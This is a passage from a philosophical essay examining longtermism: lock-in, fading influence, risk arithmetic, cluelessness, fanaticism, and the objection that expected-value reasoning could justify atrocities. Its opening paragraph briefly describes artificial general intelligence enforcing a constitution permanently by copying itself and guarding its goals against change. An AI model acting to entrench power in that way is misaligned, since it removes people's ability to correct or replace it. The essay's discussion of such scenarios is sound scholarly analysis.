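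MacAskill and Assadi argue that civilisation could become locked in, meaning that it enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Their argument relies mainly on technologies that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, might enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike a human ruling class, it could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and compare later versions with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement might also cause lock-in. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one first might keep it for good. Earlier events could also lead to lock-in. For example, a dictator might hold power for ten years, use them to secure twenty more, and then acquire the technology to make his rule permanent.

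They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but give no calculation to support this. A system that keeps learning might interpret its constitution in ways its designers never intended, and perfect copying would not prevent this. Defence in space might also be harder than they expect. Their case makes permanent damage a serious possibility but does not establish how likely it is. They add that someone who believes the effects of everything except survival fade over time should not follow Maxipok either. That person should care only about whether a civilisation descended from humanity survives, even if it is a machine civilisation that has replaced its makers.

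The case against the world government depends on how long the damage would last. The government gains 0.01 by removing the risk and loses 0.05 if the damage lasts for the whole future. The gain and loss would balance if the damage affected only a fifth of the future's value, or if it had a 20% chance of lasting for ever and an 80% chance of soon disappearing. A few thousand years of authoritarian rule in a future of a million years would lose far less value than removing the risk would gain. Someone who opposes the government on long-run grounds must therefore think it has a substantial chance of becoming permanent.

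### What a harsh rescue costs

People who defend harsh measures as necessary for survival often appeal to the size of the future. A state might propose watching everyone on Earth to stop anyone from building a weapon that could kill everyone, a kind of safeguard Bostrom has considered. Its defenders may say that the loss of privacy and freedom is trivial when trillions of lives are at stake. But if the surveillance is permanent, those trillions of people will live under it. The number of future lives multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so the case for surveillance depends on the percentage by which it makes survival more likely and the percentage by which it makes the future worse.

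That comparison can still favour very harsh measures. In 2013 Bostrom described 10–20% as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century, while stressing that such figures depend on subjective judgment. If a regime could really remove a 20% risk, establishing it would raise expected value even if it made the entire future almost 20% worse.

Counting damage to the path also gives little protection to the victims of harms that do not last. If killing a million people left civilisation's later course unchanged, the deaths would amount to one part in ten billion of Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. On this arithmetic, cutting the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion would outweigh them. MacAskill and Assadi's argument counts against a would-be saviour who plans to rule permanently, but not against one who plans to commit a single massacre and then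 hand power back.

Caring about the path also gives people more ends for which they might demand sacrifices. Bostrom already allowed that a slightly more efficient use of humanity's potential over the long run might be well worth a temporary dip in welfare. If making the whole future 1% better is worth about as much as removing a 1% risk of extinction, a movement convinced that its values are better can claim the same urgency as one trying to prevent a plague. The measures MacAskill and Assadi propose are mild. They want major treaties to expire unless states renew them, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, wide moral discussion before any irreversible decision, and no single country or company in control of advanced AI. These measures keep options open and power divided, which makes sense for people who do not yet know which values deserve to last. Someone who felt sure which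 values those were could use the same comparison with extinction risk to argue for imposing them.

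## Does the claim hold when the far future is so hard to predict?

Anyone who wants to save civilisation or improve its path has to judge which acts will help thousands of years from now. But even for political and economic predictions only about five years ahead, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that their accuracy stayed above chance, but he knows of no collection of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead. He also quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody who chooses acts rationally by their results would rely on a forecast that went beyond a few centuries.

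Tarsney thinks ignorance limits people's ability to improve the far future more than weakness does. Someone who knew the true probability of every result of every act could write instructions for governments, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to win officials' trust. Nobody has that knowledge, so he tries to estimate how much influence people have without it.

### Influence that fades

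Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research to prevent civilisation-ending pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years. He counts only the benefits of this research that come after that date.

He then supposes that later events can cancel whatever difference the research made. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and filled the gap, so that saving humanity makes no further difference. Tarsney writes r for the number of such events expected each year. The chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the research is:

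p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the research raises the chance of surviving the thousand years, and V(t) is how much better it is, per year, to have a civilisation at time t than to have none. The integral adds up the yearly benefits over all later years in which life is possible. The term e^(−rt) shrinks later benefits as a discount rate would, but only because they are less likely to happen.

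Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone alive worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. He gives two versions of V(t). In one, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. In the other, six billion people live on Earth for up to 500 million years, about as well as people do now.

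The results below are multiples of the good that the public health programmes do.

| Cancelling events (r) | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, the research is the better choice as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. Tarsney finds that plausible but far from obvious. If humanity stays on Earth, cancelling events must happen less often than about once in 83 million years, which he calls extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might well evolve here sooner. In the space scenario, the value of the research rises steeply as cancelling events become rarer, because influence that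 lasts longer also reaches a much larger civilisation. Over parts of the range, making these events ten times rarer multiplies that value by ten thousand.

The Earth-bound figures depend just as much on p, which Tarsney deliberately set very low. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. That implies 1 in 100 million for each $1 million, which is half a million times Tarsney's figure. If that held for survival over the whole thousand years, the research would beat public health even if humanity stayed on Earth and a cancelling event happened every 170 years. Someone who trusts the estimate therefore has little reason to worry about fading influence. But the estimate is a judgment with no hard evidence behind it, and without it or a similar one, the argument works only if humanity settles space.

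Tarsney thinks people should consider more than one value of r and more than one version of the future. He suggests giving at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to humanity settling space and, if it does, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to cancelling events coming no more than once in a million years. These two minimum credences are enough to make the research 47 times as good as public health, even on pessimistic assumptions about everything else. If people also give a one in a million chance to each star powering computers that run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives, the figure rises to about 160 billion.

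That last figure depends on very small probabilities. The three assumptions have a joint probability of one in a trillion, and the grant has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference, so the chance that the money saves a civilisation of this kind is about 2 in 10²⁶. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the right probability for the computers might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant. He thinks this is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. He concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if one is willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities, and that on some reasonable views of the world it survives only if one is willing to do this.

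The value of r also depends on what someone is trying to change. Tarsney infers that r is probably higher for reforming institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them anyway. This weakens the case for trajectory changes unless lock-in makes them last.

Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue in *Longtermist Myopia* (in the 2025 Oxford volume edited by Greaves and colleagues) that because effects get harder to predict over time, even people who care about the future as much as the present have reason to decide mainly by near-term results. They also pose a dilemma about work on humanity's survival. Such work achieves little if humanity will probably survive anyway, but if it probably won't, preventing one catastrophe still leaves humanity exposed to the next.

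### Danger in every century

Many people who prioritise existential risk also think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad grants them a risk of 20% and shows that a risk this high makes preventing extinction less valuable than they suppose.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of extinction in each century is r. (This r is a risk per century, whereas Tarsney's was a yearly rate that also included replacement by other species.) Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

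V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying the series by (1 − r) removes its first term and leaves the others as they were, so (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r). Rearranging gives:

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, this is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the entire future is worth only four centuries like this one. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 such centuries.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The gain is:

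f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gives humanity an extra 2% chance of a future worth five centuries, an expected gain of a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk completely gains one century, which is the most that any action affecting only this century's risk can gain.

The answer doesn't depend on the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future that survivors can expect is shorter in the same proportion. An equal absolute cut, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off the risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. At 20%, Greaves and MacAskill's 4,000 to 1 advantage over bednets also shrinks to about 2 to 1, because surviving this century would gain five centuries of ten billion lives each,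 instead of the ten thousand centuries they assumed.

Future centuries may be worth more than this one because they may have larger populations and better lives. Thorstad therefore recalculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, or to the square or cube of that number.

| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
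|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth in value strengthens the case of people who think the risk is low far more than that of people who think it is high. Cubic growth would also have to begin soon, while demographers expect the world's population to shrink. Lasting safety measures don't rescue the pessimists' case either. If the risk starts at 20% per century and value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries.

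### A dangerous period that ends

The large figures come back if the danger is temporary. Writers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's: new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a very low level once people learn to manage it. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the future after it is worth V_safe, a fractional cut f in this century's risk is worth:

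f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The first part is never more than one century. The second can be enormous, because averting extinction now gives humanity a chance to survive the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries and then enjoy a very long future.

The value of reducing risk now depends on how long the danger lasts and how safe the period after it is. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries, but only 16 if the later risk is 0.1%. With the later risk at 0.01%, the value falls to 3 centuries if the danger lasts twenty centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty, about the same as if no safe period followed. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will pass after the weekend, they should do a great deal to survive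 it, but if it will last a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and should enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect safety and finds them weak. Humanity may become wiser, for example by acting more as a single body. But some countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a government of everyone would consider the interests of fewer than ten times as many people as theirs do, while the pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of thousands. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that societies may not spend as wisely as the model requires. Settling other planets would protect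 people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Human-made dangers could follow settlers to Mars, and it will be millennia before there are colonies many light years apart.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the assumption that extinction risk stays constant. Its example is the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction assumed in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. That gives about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems reasonable, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems much too low. Some dangers come only once, so if people build a superintelligent machine and survive, that risk may not return. Some feared technologies may also turn out to be impossible. The reply suggests putting the chance that something will secure humanity's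 long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

People may also be unsure what the constant risk is. Tarsney notes that long survival is evidence that the risk was low all along, so under uncertainty the estimated risk falls the longer humanity survives. Whether this strengthens the case for reducing risk depends on the act. Cutting this century's total risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at every constant level of risk, so uncertainty about the level doesn't change its value. But deflecting a known asteroid removes a fixed amount of risk, and the value of doing so depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose it removes a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the total risk per century is certainly 20%, deflection is worth 0.00005v. If there is an even chance that the total is 20% or 0.01%, it is worth about a thousand times more.

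The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a more general reply. He argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so calling the arguments for a safe future inconclusive doesn't defeat them. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that anyone can name a scenario with huge stakes, such as a dictator forcing everybody in the future to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and that nobody should give that scenario a 1% chance. He adds that the safe future requires three strong claims to all be true: the risk is very high now, it will soon fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Elsewhere he says that without an argument for such a fall, most people would give it a chance of less than one in a million. Chappell answers, in a comment on the 2025 essay, that he was explaining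 how expected value works and that the safe future is far more credible than the carols scenario.

The disagreement is about how likely lasting safety is. For a rough calculation, suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the safe one after it lasts a billion years on average. If this scenario is certain, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160,000 centuries. At a probability of 1%, the scenario contributes 1,600 centuries to the value of the cut, and at one in a million only 0.16, barely more than the 0.1 that the cut is worth under constant danger. Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has yet given strong reasons to expect lasting safety. But he hasn't shown that it is as unlikely as one in a million, and someone who thinks the experts may have overlooked a route to safety can reasonably consider it much more likely.

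Even a very small risk of extinction would make humanity unlikely to last a billion years, though, because the risk accumulates. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds that earlier estimates overlook this, among other errors, and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the arithmetic. If the chance of extinction were only 0.001% in each thousand years, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years. It would still last about 100 million years on average, which is more than long enough for the claim about value.

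### Not knowing which way the effects point

Tarsney and Thorstad both treat preventing extinction as good and disagree only about how good it is. A deeper worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we cannot tell whether an act's remote effects are good or bad on balance. In James Lenman's well-known example from 2000, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Every act that affects who meets whom, and when, changes who is born, so even kindness to a stranger might lead to or prevent the birth of a tyrant.

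One answer is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping a stranger is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one, so the expected remote effect is zero and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Greaves accepts this reasoning for such cases in her paper *Cluelessness* (2016), but says that many important decisions are different. Saving children from malaria may affect population growth, incomes, politics and the environment for generations. There are specific reasons to expect some of these changes to be good in the long run and others to be bad, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

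Suppose an act saves one life now and will later either add a million lives or cost a million. If the probability of the good result is exactly 50%, the expected later effects cancel out, and the act is better than doing nothing because it saves one life. But the evidence may only show that the probability is between 49% and 51%. The expected later effect could then be anything from a loss of 20,000 lives to a gain of 20,000. Even if the act saved ten people now instead of one, we still couldn't tell whether it was better than doing nothing.

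Cluelessness is no argument for buying bednets instead of preventing pandemics, because bednets have remote effects too, and anyone who cares about all the consequences of an act has to include them. Someone who assigns the remote effects of both a range of probabilities instead of exact ones may be unable to rank either option above the other. Tarsney avoids this by making the substantial assumption that people should have exact probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill treat vague probabilities, arbitrary probabilities and unforeseen possibilities as separate problems.

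Chappell thinks the sceptics' reasoning rules out too much. People can reasonably believe that a new paperclip factory is more likely to increase the number of paperclips in the world than to reduce it, even though they can't trace all its effects. He argues that a principle that ruled out even this belief would rule out nearly every disputed belief, including those of philosophers. This seems a good reply to the claim that we are totally clueless about long-run effects. It is harder to apply to an act with large foreseeable effects, both good and bad, because nobody has an equivalent reason to think, for example, that faster population growth will be good in a million years.

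The answer works best for extinction. In their chapter of the Oxford volume, Greaves and Tarsney say that the far future is generally hard to influence, but that extinction and other existential catastrophes are exceptions because each has a clear mechanism that makes its effects last. They say most other ways of improving the far future depend on much more speculative chains of cause and effect. Even the case for preventing extinction assumes that the future will probably be good, but that is a single judgment about humanity, and people have some evidence to base it on.

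### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Tarsney's results depend in part on probabilities so small that most people would ignore them in daily life. Expected value counts every probability, however small. Anyone who always follows it is what philosophers call a fanatic, someone who prefers even the tiniest chance of a gain to a near-certain large one, provided the unlikely gain is big enough. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates the danger with Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to bring you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think there is more than one chance in a billion that he will keep his promise, handing it over has the higher expected value.

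The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2020) uses an example to show why this is difficult. You are about to die and hold a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, with less than one chance in 10²¹ that it works. Each trade looked sensible, but together they make it almost certain that you will die tonight.

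There are three ways to respond. You can accept every trade, which is fanaticism. You can refuse at some point, but then you turn down a reward ten times as large to avoid a 0.1% proportional fall in your chances, and a strict refuser would turn down any larger reward too. For example, if you ignore every probability below one in a million, the 13,809th trade takes your chances just below that line, so you treat the new ticket as worthless even though it offers ten times the reward at almost the same probability as the previous one. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

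Beckstead and Thomas don't conclude that fanaticism is correct. All three responses to the paradox are hard to believe, and philosophers disagree about which is least bad. But a critic can't dismiss longtermism just by calling it fanatical, because every alternative also has strange results.

Longtermism may not require fanaticism. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill observe that people sensibly wear a seat belt or a cycle helmet against a one in a million risk of dying. Their estimate for $1 billion spent on AI safety is ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000. They conclude that the probabilities might not be small enough for any plausible objection to fanaticism to apply, "at least at the societal level".

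If the effect of money is proportional to its amount, an individual who gives $10,000 has only one chance in ten billion of averting the catastrophe. The Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel of around one in a million. Under either rule, the donor should disregard the effect of the gift. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at 5 in 10¹⁶, so under his rule the donor should still count it. But a hundred thousand such donors together provide the whole $1 billion, so under Borel's rule each should ignore an effect that they should value as a group. Judging each gift as part of what the group does avoids this problem, but that isn't possible for a person who acts alone.

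Thorstad adds that the chance that the money averts a catastrophe has to be multiplied by the chances that lasting safety follows, that the population becomes enormous, and that the right moral theory judges these outcomes by expected value. In the most valuable scenarios, the product can easily fall below even Monton's limit. Under Tarsney's own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities, his pandemic example is a borderline case. He thinks the theory probably still requires people to reduce the risk, but says that other reasonable estimates would reverse that conclusion.

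### How much of the claim survives

The claim still holds for extinction if our influence fades over time, but over a shorter future than the largest estimates suggest. If events that cancel our influence come once in 100,000 years, nearly all the value of Tarsney's research arrives within the first one or two million years. The claim is weaker for reforms of institutions and values, since there is less reason to expect their effects to last. Continuing risk weakens the claim more than fading influence does. With a constant 20% risk per century and no growth, far-future effects may still be larger than near-future ones, but not overwhelmingly so. Arguing that they are overwhelmingly larger requires defending either a substantial credence in lasting safety or a low risk today.

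The claim remains plausible for preventing extinction, but cluelessness makes it doubtful for most other acts, because their distant effects might be larger than their near-term ones and we can't tell whether they would be good or bad. Worries about fanaticism are weakest for large collective projects and strongest for one person's small contribution. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists think the best work for the far future beats the near-term standard by a factor of ten or less, while others put the factor at ten thousand or more. Greaves and Tarsney think the evidence allows for that whole range.

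The same disputes affect the arithmetic behind extreme acts. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction and holds ten billion lives, survival now is worth only 50 billion lives instead of Bostrom's 10¹⁶. Killing a million people would then have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 50,000, instead of 1 in ten billion, to save more lives than it took. A government might still believe it could do that, so pessimism about the future does not reliably rule out such killing. But anyone who defends it for a reduction as small as 1 in ten billion must be right about lasting safety, the direction of the remote effects and relying on tiny probabilities. A donor who is wrong about these has spent money that could have done more good elsewhere, but a government that acted on them would have killed a million people whether it was right or wrong.

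## How does the objection about extreme means run?

If the future is worth as much as longtermists believe, even a small cut in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh almost any harm to people alive today. Critics object that these calculations therefore don't rule out killing a million people to make extinction slightly less likely, though none of the philosophers behind the calculations recommends it.

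### Singer, Torres and Crary

The best-known statement of the objection comes from the utilitarian Peter Singer (2021), who warned in a newspaper column, *The Hinge of History*, that viewing present problems in terms of existential risk can make them seem almost insignificant. It can also give people a reason to do "almost anything" that improves humanity's odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth. He wrote that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people. Singer did not suggest that today's longtermists would tolerate atrocities, but he added that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people either.

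As a utilitarian, Singer can't object that good results never justify harm. He worries about how people may use the doctrine, so he proposes reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people living now and soon. Greaves and MacAskill also set aside acts that do net harm in the near term, but they do so to simplify an argument, whereas Singer wants to limit what people do.

His historical examples don't show that the view is false. One commenter on Singer's column pointed out that people could have given the young Singer the same warning about his work on animals, since someone might use the belief that billions of animals are suffering to justify violence. Another said that if a true view is dangerous, the sensible response is to present it carefully. The objection counts against longtermism itself only if extreme conclusions follow from the view even when nobody misunderstands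 or abuses it.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes this objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres quotes Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that the world wars, the Black Death and other disasters were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that in the big picture even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres thinks this trivialises the Holocaust and gives people an excuse to play down similar atrocities in future. Torres also asks whether any means would be off limits if the end were a utopia of 10⁵⁸ people.

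Bostrom meant that these disasters had not much changed the total of human happiness and suffering or settled the fate of the species. Someone can believe that and also believe that mass murder is always wrong. But his remark matters for anyone who decides what to do by comparing totals. Their main reason not to commit an atrocity is the harm it does, and Bostrom is saying that this harm is very small on the largest scale.

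Alice Crary (2023) states the conclusion most bluntly in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that if improving humanity's chance of survival by a fraction of a percentage point is a massive moral achievement, the attempt "would justify almost any means", including steps that lead to the deaths of millions in the near term. She accepts that some longtermists actively oppose such measures, but thinks they offer few safeguards against reasoning like a murderous dictator's. Singer and Crary both credit Torres with pointing out this danger, so the agreement among the three critics is not independent evidence for the objection.

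### Popper and Berlin

The argument is older than longtermism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised utopian engineering, his term for choosing an ideal society and then rebuilding everything to reach it. He thought there was no rational way to settle disagreements about the ideal, so its supporters would have to use force against people who wanted something else. Rebuilding a society also takes a long time and causes great hardship, so the planners would have to ignore complaints and would end up suppressing reasonable criticism too. Their successors might then change the ideal, in which case people would have suffered for nothing. Popper preferred piecemeal reform aimed at definite evils such as poverty and disease, and in a later lecture he insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for the happiness of later ones.

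Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, reasoned in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that if a final harmony were possible, in which everyone was just, happy and free for ever, no sacrifice could be too great to achieve it. He thought Lenin and Mao had believed something like this. Berlin himself thought no such harmony was possible, because genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict. He added that people are certainly killed for the sake of this ideal, but it never comes within reach.

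Longtermists can answer Popper more easily than Berlin. Avital Balwit writes in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, that most longtermists are not utopians. They agree far more about what to avoid than about what to build, and they want later generations to be free to choose for themselves. Vaccine stockpiles and asteroid defences look much more like Popper's piecemeal reforms than like a plan for a perfect society. But Berlin's argument requires only a goal valuable enough to justify any sacrifice, and 10¹⁶ future lives could be such a goal even if nobody has planned how those people should live.

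### A doomsday weapon in Germany

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave the clearest example of the objection in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and intends to wipe out humanity. The evidence is credible, but the man has only a one in a million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. Häggström feared that a president who accepted Bostrom's argument and did the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

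Germany has about 83 million people. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the calculation runs:

- 10¹⁶ lives × 1/1,000,000 = 10¹⁰ lives saved in expectation;
- 10¹⁰ ÷ (8.3 × 10⁷) = about 120 lives saved for each person killed.

The attack's expected benefit would still exceed its expected harm if the lunatic's chance of success were one in 100 million. The two would be equal at about one in 120 million.

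The result changes if the president counts only the eight billion or so people now alive. Removing a one in a million risk then saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, and the attack kills 10,000 times as many. The attack would save more people than it killed, in expectation, only if the lunatic's chance of success were above about one in 100. Counting future lives lowers the probability needed to justify the attack from one in 100 to one in 120 million.

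The result also depends on which estimate of future lives the president uses. With Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 10¹⁴, the attack saves 100 million lives in expectation, only slightly more than it kills.

Balwit notes that Häggström supports longtermism and dislikes seeing critics use his example as though he didn't. He meant it to warn politicians against treating Bostrom's argument as literal guidance for policy. That is good advice, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the president's reasoning.

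### The argument in four steps

The president's reasoning has the same structure as the general objection:

1. The value of civilisation's long-run path is astronomical compared with anything at stake in the present.
2. Some act that does terrible harm now would improve that path in expectation, and by enough to make it the best option available.
3. Whatever has the best expected result is permitted, or even required.
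4. So the harmful act is permitted, or even required.

Critics who make this argument think its conclusion is so plainly wrong that at least one of the first three steps must be false. That gives anyone who believes all three a reason to give one up, but it doesn't show which one. It doesn't refute the claim that the long-run path outweighs any single outcome, which is roughly the first step, because someone can keep that claim and reject the second or third.

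The words "best option available" in the second step are essential, because an attack that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than asking the German police to look for the man. But with stakes this large, a harmless alternative has to be almost as effective as the attack. The attack is worth 10¹⁰ lives minus the 83 million it kills, or about 9.92 billion. If there is time for only one of the two, the search is better only if it has more than a 99.2% chance of finding him. A president who counted only people now alive would prefer even a search with almost no hope of success, since the attack would be far worse than doing nothing.

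Replies to the argument differ in the step they deny.

| Reply | Step denied | What it implies about attacking Germany |
|---|---|---|
| People who may never exist do not count | 1 | The attack saves about 8,000 lives in expectation and kills 83 million |
| Humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century | 1 | The attack saves about 50,000 lives in expectation and kills 83 million |
| A nuclear attack makes other catastrophes more likely | 2 | The attack may increase the risk of extinction |
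| People should ignore chances as small as one in a million | 3 | The lunatic gives the president no reason to attack |
| Killing innocent people is wrong even when it has the best result | 3 | The attack is wrong whatever the numbers are |

Crary and Torres both reject the first step. Crary doesn't think there is an impartial standpoint from which anyone could add up the wellbeing of all present and possible people, so she considers the astronomical total meaningless. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, a rejoinder to Balwit, objects to counting people who may never exist. Suppose Joey hides a bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people a thousand years from now, while Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born a thousand years from now. If both acts reduce total happiness by the same amount, someone who cares only about that total must consider them equally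 bad. If that person would torture Joey to stop him, they should also be willing to torture Suzy. Torres thinks that torturing Suzy could never be permissible, even if torturing Joey might be.

The pair of cases strongly challenges anyone who thinks that failing to create a happy person is as bad as killing one. But it doesn't refute every version of the first step. Joey's victims don't exist yet, but Torres agrees that they matter. A harmful act that prevented a permanent tyranny could likewise help an astronomical number of people who will exist either way.

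### Doing harm and failing to help

Critics often charge both that longtermism permits people to do terrible things to others and that it permits them to ignore people who are suffering now. The attack on Germany illustrates the first charge. The Current Affairs essay illustrates the second with a choice between two buttons, based on an equivalence stated by Greaves and MacAskill. One button saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point, which is also a million lives in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸). Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to choose between the buttons, and hopes that nobody else would.

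Pressing either button harms nobody, so the example shows at most that longtermists would let people die whom they could have saved. Torres then says that, given Bostrom's larger numbers, the right thing would obviously be to "sacrifice" billions of living people. "Sacrifice" could mean killing them or leaving them without help, and most people think these are very different. A rule against killing would forbid the president from attacking Germany, but it wouldn't require a donor to choose the first button. Someone could therefore accept strict limits on doing harm and still be accused of neglect.

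The critics have more direct evidence for the charge of neglect, since longtermists do recommend spending limited money on the far future instead of on relieving present suffering. Bostrom wrote that altruism is too scarce to "fritter" away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In an early version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill said that one could often begin evaluating an action by ignoring all its effects in the first hundred, or even thousand, years. Crary adds that a preoccupation with extinction makes people treat the deaths and displacement that climate change is already causing as less urgent. She also thinks it leaves unexamined the economic arrangements that produce such suffering.

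Balwit answers that nobody can work on everything, and that a person who campaigns against genocide isn't heartless for doing nothing about local murders. She says longtermists are asking where the next donation will do the most good, not how society should spend all its money. By her figures, the world was spending about $200 million a year on longtermist causes, compared with about $60 billion on ice cream. Philanthropists alone were giving $5–9 billion a year for work on climate change.

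This is a good defence of a donor who chooses pandemic research while others pay for bednets. It is a weaker defence of a government responsible for people's healthcare, because citizens have a claim on it that strangers don't have on a donor. It also depends on longtermist spending staying small. It doesn't address Crary's complaint about economic arrangements, which is about what people think needs changing as well as where the money goes. But she gives no measure of how much attention or money longtermism has drawn away from other causes, so it is hard to judge how serious that effect is.

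### Is this only the old objection to consequentialism?

Defenders commonly reply that the charge of doing harm applies to every form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best results. The third step of the argument is simply that view. Philosophers have long discussed a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs, a case that doesn't involve the far future. Defenders add that many people who aren't consequentialists would also permit a terrible act to prevent a sufficiently terrible disaster, so they have to address the case of Häggström's president too.

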